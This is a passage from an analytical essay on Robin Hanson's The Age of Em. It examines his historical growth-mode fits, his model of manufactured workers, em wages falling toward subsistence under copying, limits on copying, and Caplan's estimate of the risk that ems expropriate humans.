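Hanson explains modern wealth partly by the slow, expensive way humans make babies, which has barely improved while other technologies have advanced quickly. This explains why population could not keep up with very fast economic growth, but not why richer people chose to have fewer children. He regards the present as a temporary "dreamtime" that will end as groups with higher birth rates grow. This argument from selection could well be right, but we can't tell from it when the dreamtime will end, and human generations are long enough that behaviour disfavoured by selection can last for centuries.

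The argument is safer for ems on both counts, because copying takes little time and the number of copies depends on whether somebody can profit from making another, not on how many children a family wants. Hanson's prediction about em numbers therefore does not depend on the link that broke.

### What comparisons among humans can test

The regularities that lasted describe totals for many people constrained by distance and crowding, while the ones that changed describe what people think is fair and how many children they want. These four cases suggest giving more weight to constraints than to tastes, but they are too few to establish a general pattern, particularly since researchers publish striking matches or exceptions more readily than mixed results.

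In the Mexican data, the largest tenth of households had 40 to 50% of all house area in every period. Ortman and colleagues conclude that the gains from living in large groups may be universal, but that societies have much more freedom in how they divide those gains. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict an em city's total output and still know little about who benefits.

All of these comparisons are between people with the same kind of brain. Assyrian traders, Aztec builders and Machiguenga farmers differed in tools, laws, religion and ways of making a living, so the tests show only what happens when institutions and technology change and the mind stays the same. Hanson agrees that human minds have not changed fundamentally in the last hundred thousand years, despite all the new ways people have found to organize them. He told Wright that the differences among human groups are not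 a reliable guide to the "vast space of possible minds".

This matters less for ems, because they are assumed to have human minds. A designed AI would still face physical limits, and selection would still act on it if it had competitors, but a behavioural parameter from human data would be only a guess until someone measured it in groups of AI agents. Even among humans, economists worry that measured relations will fail when policy changes, a problem they call the Lucas critique.

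### Whether to attempt it at all

Some social scientists would not extend these theories to the future. Musgrave (2016), a political scientist who reviewed *The Age of Em*, explained that all the evidence about human societies lies in the past, and that theorizing about the future can look like "playing tennis without a net". He still thought the right amount of effort to spend on it was well above zero, because businesses and governments already pay for such work and almost everyone alive will live in the future.

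Hanson compares his work to economic history, in which scholars also try to describe a whole society from scattered evidence and use theory to fill the gaps. He has fewer facts, so he relies on stated assumptions instead. The comparison of methods is fair, but historians' claims can be tested in a way his cannot. For example, Barjamovic and colleagues name an unsurveyed mound, Akşehir Karahöyük, as a possible site of the lost city of Purušhaddum, and an archaeologist could dig there to check.

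Caplan welcomed the attempt despite his objections. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he called the book "hard social science fiction", meaning that Hanson tries to respect the known laws of social science as well as physics. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wrote that futurism informed by social science deserves far more attention.

The political scientist Henry Farrell was more doubtful. He wrote in Washington Monthly that he had enjoyed the book but did not believe social science could support such specific predictions. His reasons loosely follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that history depends partly on what people will come to know, which nobody can predict. Hanson avoids some of this difficulty by assuming the main invention at the start, but he cannot assume everything the ems might invent in an era that he expects to contain a thousand or more years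 of experience.

Farrell's other objection is that Hanson assumes competition quickly leads to the most efficient arrangement, a complaint Alexander also made. Farrell sees only limited convergence in real markets, for instance in how firms organize themselves, and he suspects that politics and the tendency of like to associate with like explain at least as much of it as efficiency does. His objection doesn't affect the simpler results of selection, such as the closure of firms that cannot pay for their hardware, but it does weaken any prediction that ems will adopt a particular institution because it is the best one available.

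Hanson conceded to Wright that somebody a thousand years ago would have found the Industrial Revolution very hard to anticipate, and that this should make forecasters cautious. Farrell would prefer social scientists to follow the anthropologist Ernest Gellner and identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, without trying to pick one. On this approach, the 15-kilometre limit would still be a finding about fast ems, but the twelve-hour working day would be one possibility among several.

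## Estimating how fast the new economy would grow

In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years today. Hanson has two arguments for such a jump. In the first, he extends a pattern in the history of world output, an approach that does not depend on what causes the next change. In the second, he uses a standard model of economic growth to work out what happens when firms can manufacture workers. The two arguments lead to quite different growth rates.

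### Two million years of world output

Nobody recorded world output before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and at that level output per person is roughly a linear function of the population growth rate. Hanson took De Long's series and replaced its oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

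Many of these figures are uncertain. The population figures from 10,000 BC onwards come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes their method as "educated guess-work". For the two million years before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only the two estimates he added himself.

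He then looked for a simple formula that could reproduce the series, starting with a sum of exponential curves, each representing a part of the economy that grows at its own steady rate. A fast-growing part can stay too small to notice for a long time and then overtake everything else. He needed four curves for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. Three of them matched hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year curve had no obvious meaning, and seemed necessary only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to reproduce.

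Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

$$C = (x^{a} + y^{a})^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. The higher *a* is, the sharper the changeover. Three curves were now enough. The best value of *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land. For the change from farming to industry it was only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

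The new formula fits the data only slightly better than the plain sum, with an average error of 1.7% instead of 1.8% and the same number of adjustable parameters. But Hanson prefers it, and it greatly changes the doubling time for the industrial mode, to 6.3 years. Under this formula, the economy has been growing more slowly than that because the long changeover is only half finished.

### Dividing by the earlier speed-ups

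Hanson estimated the next doubling time by assuming that the next mode would outpace industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. As hunting's predecessor, he used the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The last column shows the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by each speed-up.

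| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | none | none |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from his choice of formula. The four-curve sum fits the same history almost as well, but with it the same calculation starts from a doubling time of 15 years and gives a next doubling time of 0.05 (about three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson's more recent rounded doubling times (250,000, 900 and 15 years) give speed-ups of roughly 280 and 60, and so a next doubling time of 20 days or three months. In 2023 he wrote of an economy that "may double every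 few months or faster", in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*.

Such a change would come with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, a growth mode that doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the world's growth rate by 6%, for example from 4.3% a year to 4.6%. The year before, the increase was under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

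He chose 2041 only as an example, because the history is much less informative about dates. If industry produced as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the preferred formula would put the next change in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he published them. He got later dates, 2067 and 2075, by counting the doublings of each curve instead of those of total output.

Hanson also checked what he would have predicted using only data up to 1900. The four-curve sum forecasts 35-fold growth in world output over the next century, and actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred formula forecasts only 22-fold growth, because it delays the changeover to industry until about 2060 instead of 2020, but it gives almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of dates.

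Growth since 2000 counts against the preferred formula. The formula puts growth at the 2020 crossover halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every twelve or thirteen years. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If industry has no hidden 6.3-year doubling time, the estimate of one or two weeks has no starting point, and the less exact range from the four-curve sum is the better guide.

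### What changes when firms can manufacture workers

Hanson's reason for expecting ems in particular to make an economy grow faster comes from his 1998 growth model, which multiplies technology *A* by powers of labour, computers and other capital. The historical pattern does not explain why ems would have this effect.

In Hanson's main example, the exponents are 0.25 for labour (*α*), 0.5 for other capital (*β*) and 0.02 for computers (*γ*). If an economy doubles its buildings, machines and computers but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 43%, because 2 to the power 0.52 is about 1.43. There are too few people to make full use of the extra equipment, so each further machine adds less output than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it prevents an economy from growing quickly for long just by investing more. If firms can manufacture workers,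 the economy can double them along with everything else, and output rises by 71%. Hanson deliberately chose exponents that add up to less than one. If they added up to one, doubling all the inputs would double output, and diminishing returns would disappear.

To get growth rates, he assumes that investors buy each kind of capital until it earns the usual return, and that this return stays constant. Ordinary capital then grows as fast as output. Computers multiply faster than output because they keep getting cheaper. If technology improves at rate *a*, the human population grows at rate *h*, and computer prices fall at rate *d*, then output grows at

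$$g = \frac{a + \alpha h + \gamma d}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

while all workers are human, and at

$$g = \frac{a + (\alpha + \gamma)\, d}{1 - \alpha - \beta - \gamma}$$

once nearly all of them are machines. Hanson sets *a* at 1% and *h* at 1.5%, and lets computer prices halve every two years, so *d* is about 35%. Growth is then 4.3% a year with human workers, a doubling every 16 years, and 45% a year with manufactured ones, a doubling every 18 months. (Wages per worker fall as this happens.)

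Most of the increase in Hanson's main example comes from the rapidly falling price of the computers that the manufactured workers run on. If computer prices fell no faster than other prices, *d* would be zero, and manufactured workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%.

When he raised the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time fell to less than six months. When he kept some jobs for humans only, with an exponent of 0.05 for their labour, it rose to 27 months. Jobs that machines can't do could slow growth much more if they are hard to work around, as in the economist Charles Jones's weak-link model. If technology improves with production experience, the results become very sensitive to the exponent on human labour. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Because such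 a small change matters so much, the model is useful for showing that growth would speed up, but not for estimating exactly how much.

The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production completely, so that machines can make more machines, would sharply raise growth even if machines did no research. *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical article from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that forecasts of explosive growth rely on the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. The article still predicts that growth will accelerate, but by orders of magnitude less than those forecasts. Its objection to the AK model applies less to Hanson's main example, which keeps some diminishing returns.

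Hanson also assumes that new capital is available instantly and never wears out. But building chip factories and power stations takes time, which limits how quickly the economy can double. The research institute Forethought estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. It expects doubling times of days or weeks only from nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that assemble materials and copy themselves.

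Hanson's two arguments briefly agreed. In 1998 he defended his model's 18-month doubling time by noting that his work on growth modes pointed to a doubling time of one to two years, starting around 2025. He then revised his analysis of the history and got a doubling time of weeks, while the model still gave 18 months. The year 2025 also passed without any such change. Because Hanson's main example supports only a doubling time of a year or two, a forecast that an em economy would double every few weeks has to rely on the historical pattern or on an additional assumption about manufacturing.

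### Two transitions and a rule of inference

The historical pattern contains three modes of economic growth, so it has only two speed-ups. Hanson gets a third speed-up from the growth of animal brains, but he admits that this is not obviously comparable to growth in output.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what rule of inference justifies extending the trend from past economic transitions. It gives the example of predicting what a very large nuclear bomb would do to New York. Someone making that prediction would work from the energy released and the damage it would cause, and would not be reassured to hear that past economic transitions took years. The paper suggests that people probably decide whether a trend is relevant by first working out the causes, in which case the trend adds little.

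In his paper, Hanson assumes that the speed-up at each transition comes from the same fixed distribution, so he treats past speed-ups as a sample of what to expect. Nobody can test this properly with only two past speed-ups. He made the same assumption about the number of times output doubles within a mode, which gave him the dates of 1976 and 1996.

In the comments, Hanson replied that his critic called these rates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating them. That is a reasonable answer to someone who predicts an even faster explosion from pure reasoning about intelligence. It is a weaker answer to someone who estimates growth from factories and hardware prices, because that method does offer another basis and gives slower growth.

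In a forum discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objected that Hanson did not specify what kind of errors to expect between his formulas and the data. If a researcher may treat any gap between curve and data as noise, every curve fits, including the outline of the Manhattan skyline. Another participant pointed out that a formula with more adjustable parameters should start with a lower probability, because it can be wrong in more ways.

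One study also casts doubt on whether farming caused a speed-up. Published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences and reported in TerraDaily's *New research shows same growth rate for farming non farming prehistoric people*, it found that societies taking up agriculture grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. The researchers suggest that climate or biology determined the growth rate for most of the last 12,000 years. Hanson could reply that both groups may have been growing much faster than people did a million years ago, which would preserve the speed-up in his data. But farming would no longer explain that speed-up, which would make it a poor model for one that ems are supposed to cause.

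### Caplan's objection

Caplan, whom Hanson had thanked for comments on the growth paper, rejected the conclusion in his list of verdicts on the book at Econlib. He wrote that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month, because it faces too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim for which Hanson has no extraordinary evidence.

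Two readers challenged Caplan in the comments. Elias Hakansson argued that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a connected place to put them, and saw no reason why these couldn't double every month. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Caplan to name the bottleneck that no amount of technological progress could double within a year, and suggested nanotechnology as a way around the obvious ones. Caplan had not put a number on any of his bottlenecks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of this debate, finds the same weakness in many arguments against explosive growth. People name something that will run short but do not calculate how much growth is possible before it does.

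Caplan is right to doubt that the economy would double every month. Two past speed-ups in growth, measured with guessed populations, are not extraordinary evidence, and Hakansson only asserted that hardware and power supplies could double that fast. But the claim that the economy will never double in a year is also strong, and Caplan supports it with even less evidence. He is partly rejecting Hanson's assumption of light regulation when he cites political bottlenecks. The technological bottlenecks depend on how long it takes to build things, and Forethought's estimate of about a year for robot factories, if roughly right, puts annual doubling near the limit of what is possible without new physics or nanotechnology.

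### Steady acceleration and constant increments

Other researchers find no separate modes in economic history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population in which the growth rate rises continuously. The essay *1960* (2019) explains the mechanism as a feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. If a population's first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings takes less than 2,000 years in total. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, which von Foerster put at Friday, 13 November 2026.

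Hanson tested a curve of this type on his own data. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, far worse than either of his formulas. But it also had fewer parameters to adjust, and made no allowance for chance events such as epidemics. Roodman added random shocks to the idea in a paper that he wrote in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026. Leaving out the shocks and some smaller terms, his equation for the growth rate *g* of world output *Y* is

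$$g = sY^{B}$$

where *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, growth accelerates as the economy gets larger. From data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He suggests it may still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth could destroy something the economy needs and cause it to collapse. He thinks the result mainly shows that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look.

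Output per person in the leading economies has grown at nearly the same rate for 200 years, which is the main difficulty for Roodman's model. His model implies that the growth rate should have kept rising, whereas Hanson's implies that it stays roughly constant within a mode and then jumps. Roodman responds in *Modeling the human trajectory*, his plain-language summary for Coefficient Giving, that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. He also concedes that growth may speed up in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted. But he knows of no simple theory that produces such episodes, and he thinks Hanson's model has much the same implications as his own, since a mode in which the economy doubles every few days could soon give way to one in which it doubles every few seconds.

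A third reading points to slower growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that total factor productivity in the United States, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, has grown by a steady amount each year. Economists usually assume that it grows by a steady percentage. If productivity in 1947 counts as 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but it is now less than 1% because productivity is much higher. In data from 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assumed steady percentage growth had errors 30 to 60% larger than those that assumed steady amounts.

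If American productivity keeps growing by constant yearly increments, it will take more than a century to double again. In Roodman's model, world output explodes before 2050, and Hanson expects the economy's doubling time to fall suddenly to months or less at some point in the next few centuries. The evidence for constant increments is the best of the three, because it comes from measured economies and from forecasts checked against later data. But it also covers the shortest period, and in that period the pattern broke when the yearly American increment more than tripled in the 1930s. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their models could have predicted this break, and an economy of manufactured workers would be a much larger one.

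Their finding would also lower the growth rate in Hanson's model only slightly. Total factor productivity corresponds roughly to *A* in his production function. If *A* grew by constant amounts, its percentage growth would eventually fall towards zero, but this would reduce the em economy's overall growth only from 45% to about 41% a year, a doubling every 20 months instead of every 18. The remaining growth comes from computers halving in price every two years, so the model would seriously overestimate growth only if hardware progress slowed in the same way.

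## Working out wages when workers can be copied

In Hanson's growth model, investors build artificial workers as long as each one earns more than it costs. In his 1994 article, he looks at the same decision from the worker's side and explains why ems would keep agreeing to make copies until wages fell close to subsistence.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself to exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would have to start from scratch. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough to reach some minimum standard of living.

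If lawyers earn much more than that minimum, the copy does not even need a gift to start with. A lender can pay for her hardware, and she can repay the loan from her wages and still be glad to exist. She needs no childhood and no law school, and she can accept the same offer the next day. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down a little. Copying stops when the margin has gone:

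$$w^{*} = m + r$$

Here *w\** is the yearly wage, *r* is the yearly repayment on the hardware, and *m* is the lowest yearly income at which any competing em would still agree to be copied. This income covers energy, cooling and anything else that em insists on having.

An em who insists on higher wages than the others stops copying herself earlier, while the others keep going. Hanson's argument therefore needs only a few ems who are willing to copy. An em who will work for very little can fill every job in her profession, whereas a human can fill only one. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough such ems to prevent them from conspiring to keep wages high. By the end, there are more lawyers than ever, but many of the first lawyers have lost their work, and a large fraction of the current ones are copies of one woman.

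The same argument applies to trades in which no em is trained. If the wage there exceeds an em's minimum plus the cost of training, a lender can profit by funding a copy to learn the trade. Hanson expected janitors to be safe from em competition for longer than programmers, because early ems would lack good bodies.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's second Econlib post about the book, asked why ems would want as many ems as possible to exist. He pointed out that Malthus relied on sexual desire, and that birth control has weakened the link between that desire and population. Hanson's lawyer has no such desire, but Hanson's argument requires only that the lender and the employer profit.

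### An illustrative market for lawyers

How many copies it takes to bring the wage down depends on the elasticity of demand for labour, which is roughly the percentage by which employers increase hiring when the wage falls by 1%. If the elasticity *ε* is constant, a fall in the wage from *w*₀ to *w*₁ changes the workforce from *L*₀ to *L*₁ as follows:

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \left(\frac{w_0}{w_1}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

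The figures below are invented for illustration. One million lawyers earn $60,000 a year each, and an em lawyer's running cost and loan repayment come to $6,000. The last row is an estimate of how much people who buy legal work gain from the fall in wages.

| | Before copying | After, elasticity 2 | After, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Number of lawyers | 1 million | 100 million | 3.2 million |
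| Total wage bill | $60 billion | $600 billion | $19 billion |
| Yearly gain to buyers | none | $540 billion | $82 billion |

When the elasticity is 2, the workforce grows 100-fold and the total wage bill rises tenfold, so each lawyer earns a tenth as much as before.

When the elasticity is 0.5, the workforce grows only about 3.2-fold, and lawyers as a group earn about a third of what they used to. Society still gains overall, because the $82 billion benefit to buyers is more than the $60 billion that the original lawyers earned. But a displaced human lawyer gets none of that benefit unless she buys a lot of legal work or owns shares in firms that do.

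Hanson's 1998 growth model suggests that, in the economy as a whole, the total wage bill rises as copying lowers wages. With the exponents in his main example, the elasticity of demand for labour is about 1.3 while buildings, machines and computers stay fixed, and about 2.1 once investors have adjusted them. Both figures are above 1, so employment grows by a larger proportion than wages fall. A single profession could easily behave differently, because clients may need only a limited number of contracts.

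The margin can also close because the cost of computing rises. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that a growing number of ems would bid up the price of computing while their wages fell. Hardware owners would then collect part of the gain.

### Malthus and the farming era

In farming societies the reproducible input was people and the scarce one was land. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes their production function as

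$$Y = A\,F(T, L)$$

where *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Technology improved very slowly and nobody could make more land, so each additional worker added less to output than the one before.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, work out where this leads. In their model, income per worker is

$$y = \left(\frac{A T}{L}\right)^{\theta}$$

with *θ* between 0 and 1. Each adult spends a share *s* of income on children, and a child costs *q* to raise, so the number of surviving children per adult is *sy*/*q*. If that number is above one, the population grows and income per worker falls. The population stops growing when each adult has exactly one surviving child, which happens at an income of

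$$y^{*} = \frac{q}{s}$$

In this result, long-run income doesn't depend on technology or land. A better plough makes farmers richer for a while, but they raise more children, and the larger population brings income back to where it was. In this model, survivors of the Black Death have more land each, and so higher incomes, until population growth removes the advantage.

Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured how good each country's land was for farming, and used the time since its people took up agriculture as a proxy for technology. In 1500, across 147 countries, 1% higher land productivity was associated with 0.58% higher population density, and 1% more years of farming with 1.09% higher density. Neither had a statistically significant effect on income per person, and the estimated effects were about a tenth the size of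 those on density.

To check that early farming itself caused the higher density, they used the number of wild plants and animals in each region in prehistory that could be domesticated. The effect of farming was, if anything, larger. They could not repeat this check for income, because too few countries have income estimates that old. The population figures come from the McEvedy and Jones atlas, whose method involved much guessing. The evidence therefore supports Malthus's claim about population better than his claim about income, though it is consistent with both.

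*The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* points out that climate, migration, disease and war often kept real populations far from the equilibrium. *Time, scarcity, and abundance* discusses the work of the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that a growing population gives farmers a reason to invest labour in their land and adopt better techniques, so that population drives technology as well as the reverse. Ashraf and Galor's model can accommodate this, because income still returns to *q*/*s* as long as births respond to income.

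Economists usually describe two ways that wages affect population, as in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870. When wages fall, people have fewer children (the preventive check) and more people die (the positive check). Both checks would have close equivalents for ems. Low wages would discourage new copies, and an em who could not pay for hardware would face what Hanson calls eviction from its brain and body.

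### The escape, and why Hanson expects it to end

After about 1800, income per person rose roughly tenfold worldwide. Korinek's production function for the industrial era replaces land with capital *K*:

$$Y = A\,F(K, L)$$

Firms can build more capital, but the number of workers grows slowly, so labour becomes the scarce input and wages rise. In advanced countries, output has grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it.

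Hanson treats this as an exception to the subsistence wages of earlier eras. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, he adds that almost all animals have lived at subsistence level and that a billion people still do. Caplan answered that no middle-class parent would feel better hearing this about their child's future. Hanson replied that he had not meant it to reassure.

A long history of low wages would prove little about the future if the change that ended it were permanent. Hanson's "dreamtime" argument that the change is temporary is based on birth rates. In 1994 he gave the example of the Hutterites, an American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. If every couple in the world raised nine children, the population would double about every 12 to 14 years, slightly faster than the world economy does now.

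Ems could multiply much faster than that. If they did, workers would return to the Malthusian conditions that existed before the industrial era.

### Costly copies and reluctant ems

Copying has to be cheap for any of this to happen. In the equation, expensive hardware raises *r*, and if *m* + *r* exceeds the human wage, nobody makes a copy. An em that needs 10,000 advanced AI chips, the lower figure in the estimate given earlier, would cost far more to run than almost any worker earns. Training adds to the cost, and Hanson expected em labour to sell for substantially more than its running cost in trades where somebody had to recover a large training investment, much as software does today.

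The copies also have to be willing to work for low wages. Hanson conceded that few of the people who would make productive ems today would work for subsistence wages, so wages might stop falling at a point set by people's values. He thought this limit would drop, because lenders would look for the rare candidates who accept the least, and their copies would soon make up most of the population. He did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, since a lineage that gave up productive rest or training would fall behind.

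Caplan thinks the ems' consent would be irrelevant, because humans would own them. The wage would be whatever an owner has to spend to keep a slave working. Hanson argued in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and that most people in history have not been slaves even where competition was strong. Caplan replied that the research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit and delivered a bomb quickly. He added that owners would know how much each copy could do, so they could set harsh quotas without wasting punishment on workers already at their limit.

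One weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy, and Hanson's best examples, the most productive people alive today, are all free to quit. The dispute matters a great deal for how ems would live, but much less for the price of their work, which ends up near the cost of running them either way.

### Laws against copying

A government could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes said he would favour reproductive limits on ems, along with familiar labour laws. For example, a law could reserve 30% of an em's computing time for its own enrichment, or cap its working week at 50 hours.

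Hanson replied that the only way to raise em wages far above the cost of making ems is to prevent most of them from existing. In the lawyer example, if the elasticity is 2, a government must prevent 99 million of the 100 million lawyers from existing to keep the wage at $60,000. Hanson thinks it is good to create lives worth living, so he counts their absence as a loss, while Hughes holds that only existing people have rights. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, raises the further question of whether many nearly identical lives are worth many times as much as one.

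Hanson argues that a minimum wage for ems would be hard to enforce. In his example, hardware for an em costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. John Smith, who needs 10,000 workers for a new business, would pay $1,000,000 a year if he obeyed the law. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run ems efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. They would have to do this in every country, since a single one without the rule could attract the whole industry. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but he expected better technology to make enforcement cheaper.

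Hanson guessed that regulation could not raise em wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level. He gave no calculation, but even this limit allows more of what Hughes proposed than the tone of the debate suggests. Reserving 30% of computing time would give ems a good deal more time to themselves and raise the hardware cost of an hour's work by only 43%, so the temptation to cheat would be modest. A law meant to restore human wages would create a stronger temptation.

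Shulman argues that competition between countries would undermine even effective national laws, because a country that permitted unrestricted copying could soon dominate the others. His argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. A country that started six months early would grow about 400-fold before its rivals began if its economy doubled every three weeks. If it doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, the country would grow only about 26% in that time, and the others would have time to negotiate.

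### Copy families and a single dominant power

Copies of one person might limit their own numbers without a law requiring it. Shulman suggests that some would form "superorganisms", groups of related ems who share stable values and would accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could avoid making too many copies and keep the profits, which would help it pay for research into better training.

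In the illustrative market, if one clan controlled all legal work and the elasticity were 2, its most profitable wage would be $12,000, twice the cost of a copy. It would run 25 million lawyers and make a profit of $150 billion a year. Even under this perfect monopoly, the wage would fall 80% from its original level. With an elasticity of 0.5, the clan would do better to make no copies, since every extra lawyer would reduce its total income. A cartel therefore seriously threatens Hanson's conclusion only where demand is inelastic and no rival clan can do the work nearly as well.

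In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that shared values would hold large groups together. Evolution and competition between firms have produced strong loyalty in small units such as bodies and teams, but much less in species or nations. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and replacing them all with one standard version would lose that knowledge. He thought property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply, especially because an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. But he accepted that one intensively trained em might supply all the workers for some range of tasks.

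Shulman's larger claim is that superorganisms could help to create a singleton, a single power able to control competition across the world. Governments that distrust each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies whose loyalties they had tested thoroughly. After each short period of work, the inspectors would return to a saved state, so they could not change sides or carry secrets home. A singleton could limit copying everywhere and keep wages at any level it chose.

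Hanson replied that Shulman had shown at most that em organizations would be somewhat larger than human ones. That is a fair reading of the historical evidence, but no human government has had inspectors it could copy and reset, and Hanson does not discuss them in his reply. If such inspectors worked, they would solve the enforcement problem he had raised with Hughes, so Hanson's assumption of unrestricted copying is less secure in a world of ems than it would be among humans.

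### Biological humans as owners

Few humans could compete with ems for work, so people's living standards would depend on what they owned. Caplan summed up this view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that population growth makes people richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objected that the real division is between capital and labour, with owners living in plenty and workers at subsistence, as Karl Marx predicted.

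The correction is a good one, because a human without property would be on the losing side of the division. In 1994 Hanson argued that most humans would gain if they held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems. He advised readers to diversify, and even to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other investments. Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income and asked Hanson to think of the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day and have little to diversify. Hanson was open to redistribution but unsure who should count as poor. Ems would have the least money per head, so a tax on ems to support humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

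The two economists also disagree about how much humans would own. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson expects the share of income that humans control to fall slowly, while Caplan thinks humans would keep all the wealth because ems would be property.

All of this assumes that ems leave human property alone. Caplan tested the assumption with some arithmetic. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Fast ems live through many generations in one human year, and if there are *n* of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

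$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{n}$$

Caplan's answer of about 40% a year requires roughly 100 generations a year, or one every ten subjective years at a thousand times human speed. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 a year, and the annual risk would be 18%. Over an em era of two years, the total risk would be about 33% with 25-year generations and 64% with Caplan's figure.

Caplan made up the 0.5% figure, and a tenth of that would make the yearly risk about 5% even with 100 generations a year. But 100 human generations is around 2,500 years, and no state has protected its property owners without interruption for that long, so it is hard to be confident that the true figure is much lower than 0.5%.

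Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but said Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for a promise. He added that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two of the em era. Caplan replied that his calculation was about that very year, and asked what was wrong with it.

Hanson hopes ems would not seize human property, because they would rely on the same courts, banks and political systems as humans. In the 1994 article he asks why short people don't kill the tall. One reason is that they would fear which group might be next, and another is that some of their best friends are tall. Ems who seized human property would likewise make their own less safe.

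According to the article, this protection is more likely to fail when groups live apart. Violence is more common between neighbouring nations or segregated classes, for example, so Hanson advised against banishing ems to space or the seas. Yet in *The Age of Em* the ems crowd into a few hot cities and run a thousand times faster than the retired humans who live elsewhere. Few ems would have a human friend or be able to talk with a human at normal speed. Human owners would have to rely mainly on shared courts and banks for protection, and governments have often seized the property of one unpopular group while leaving everyone else's alone.

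## Deriving cities, firms and daily life from costs

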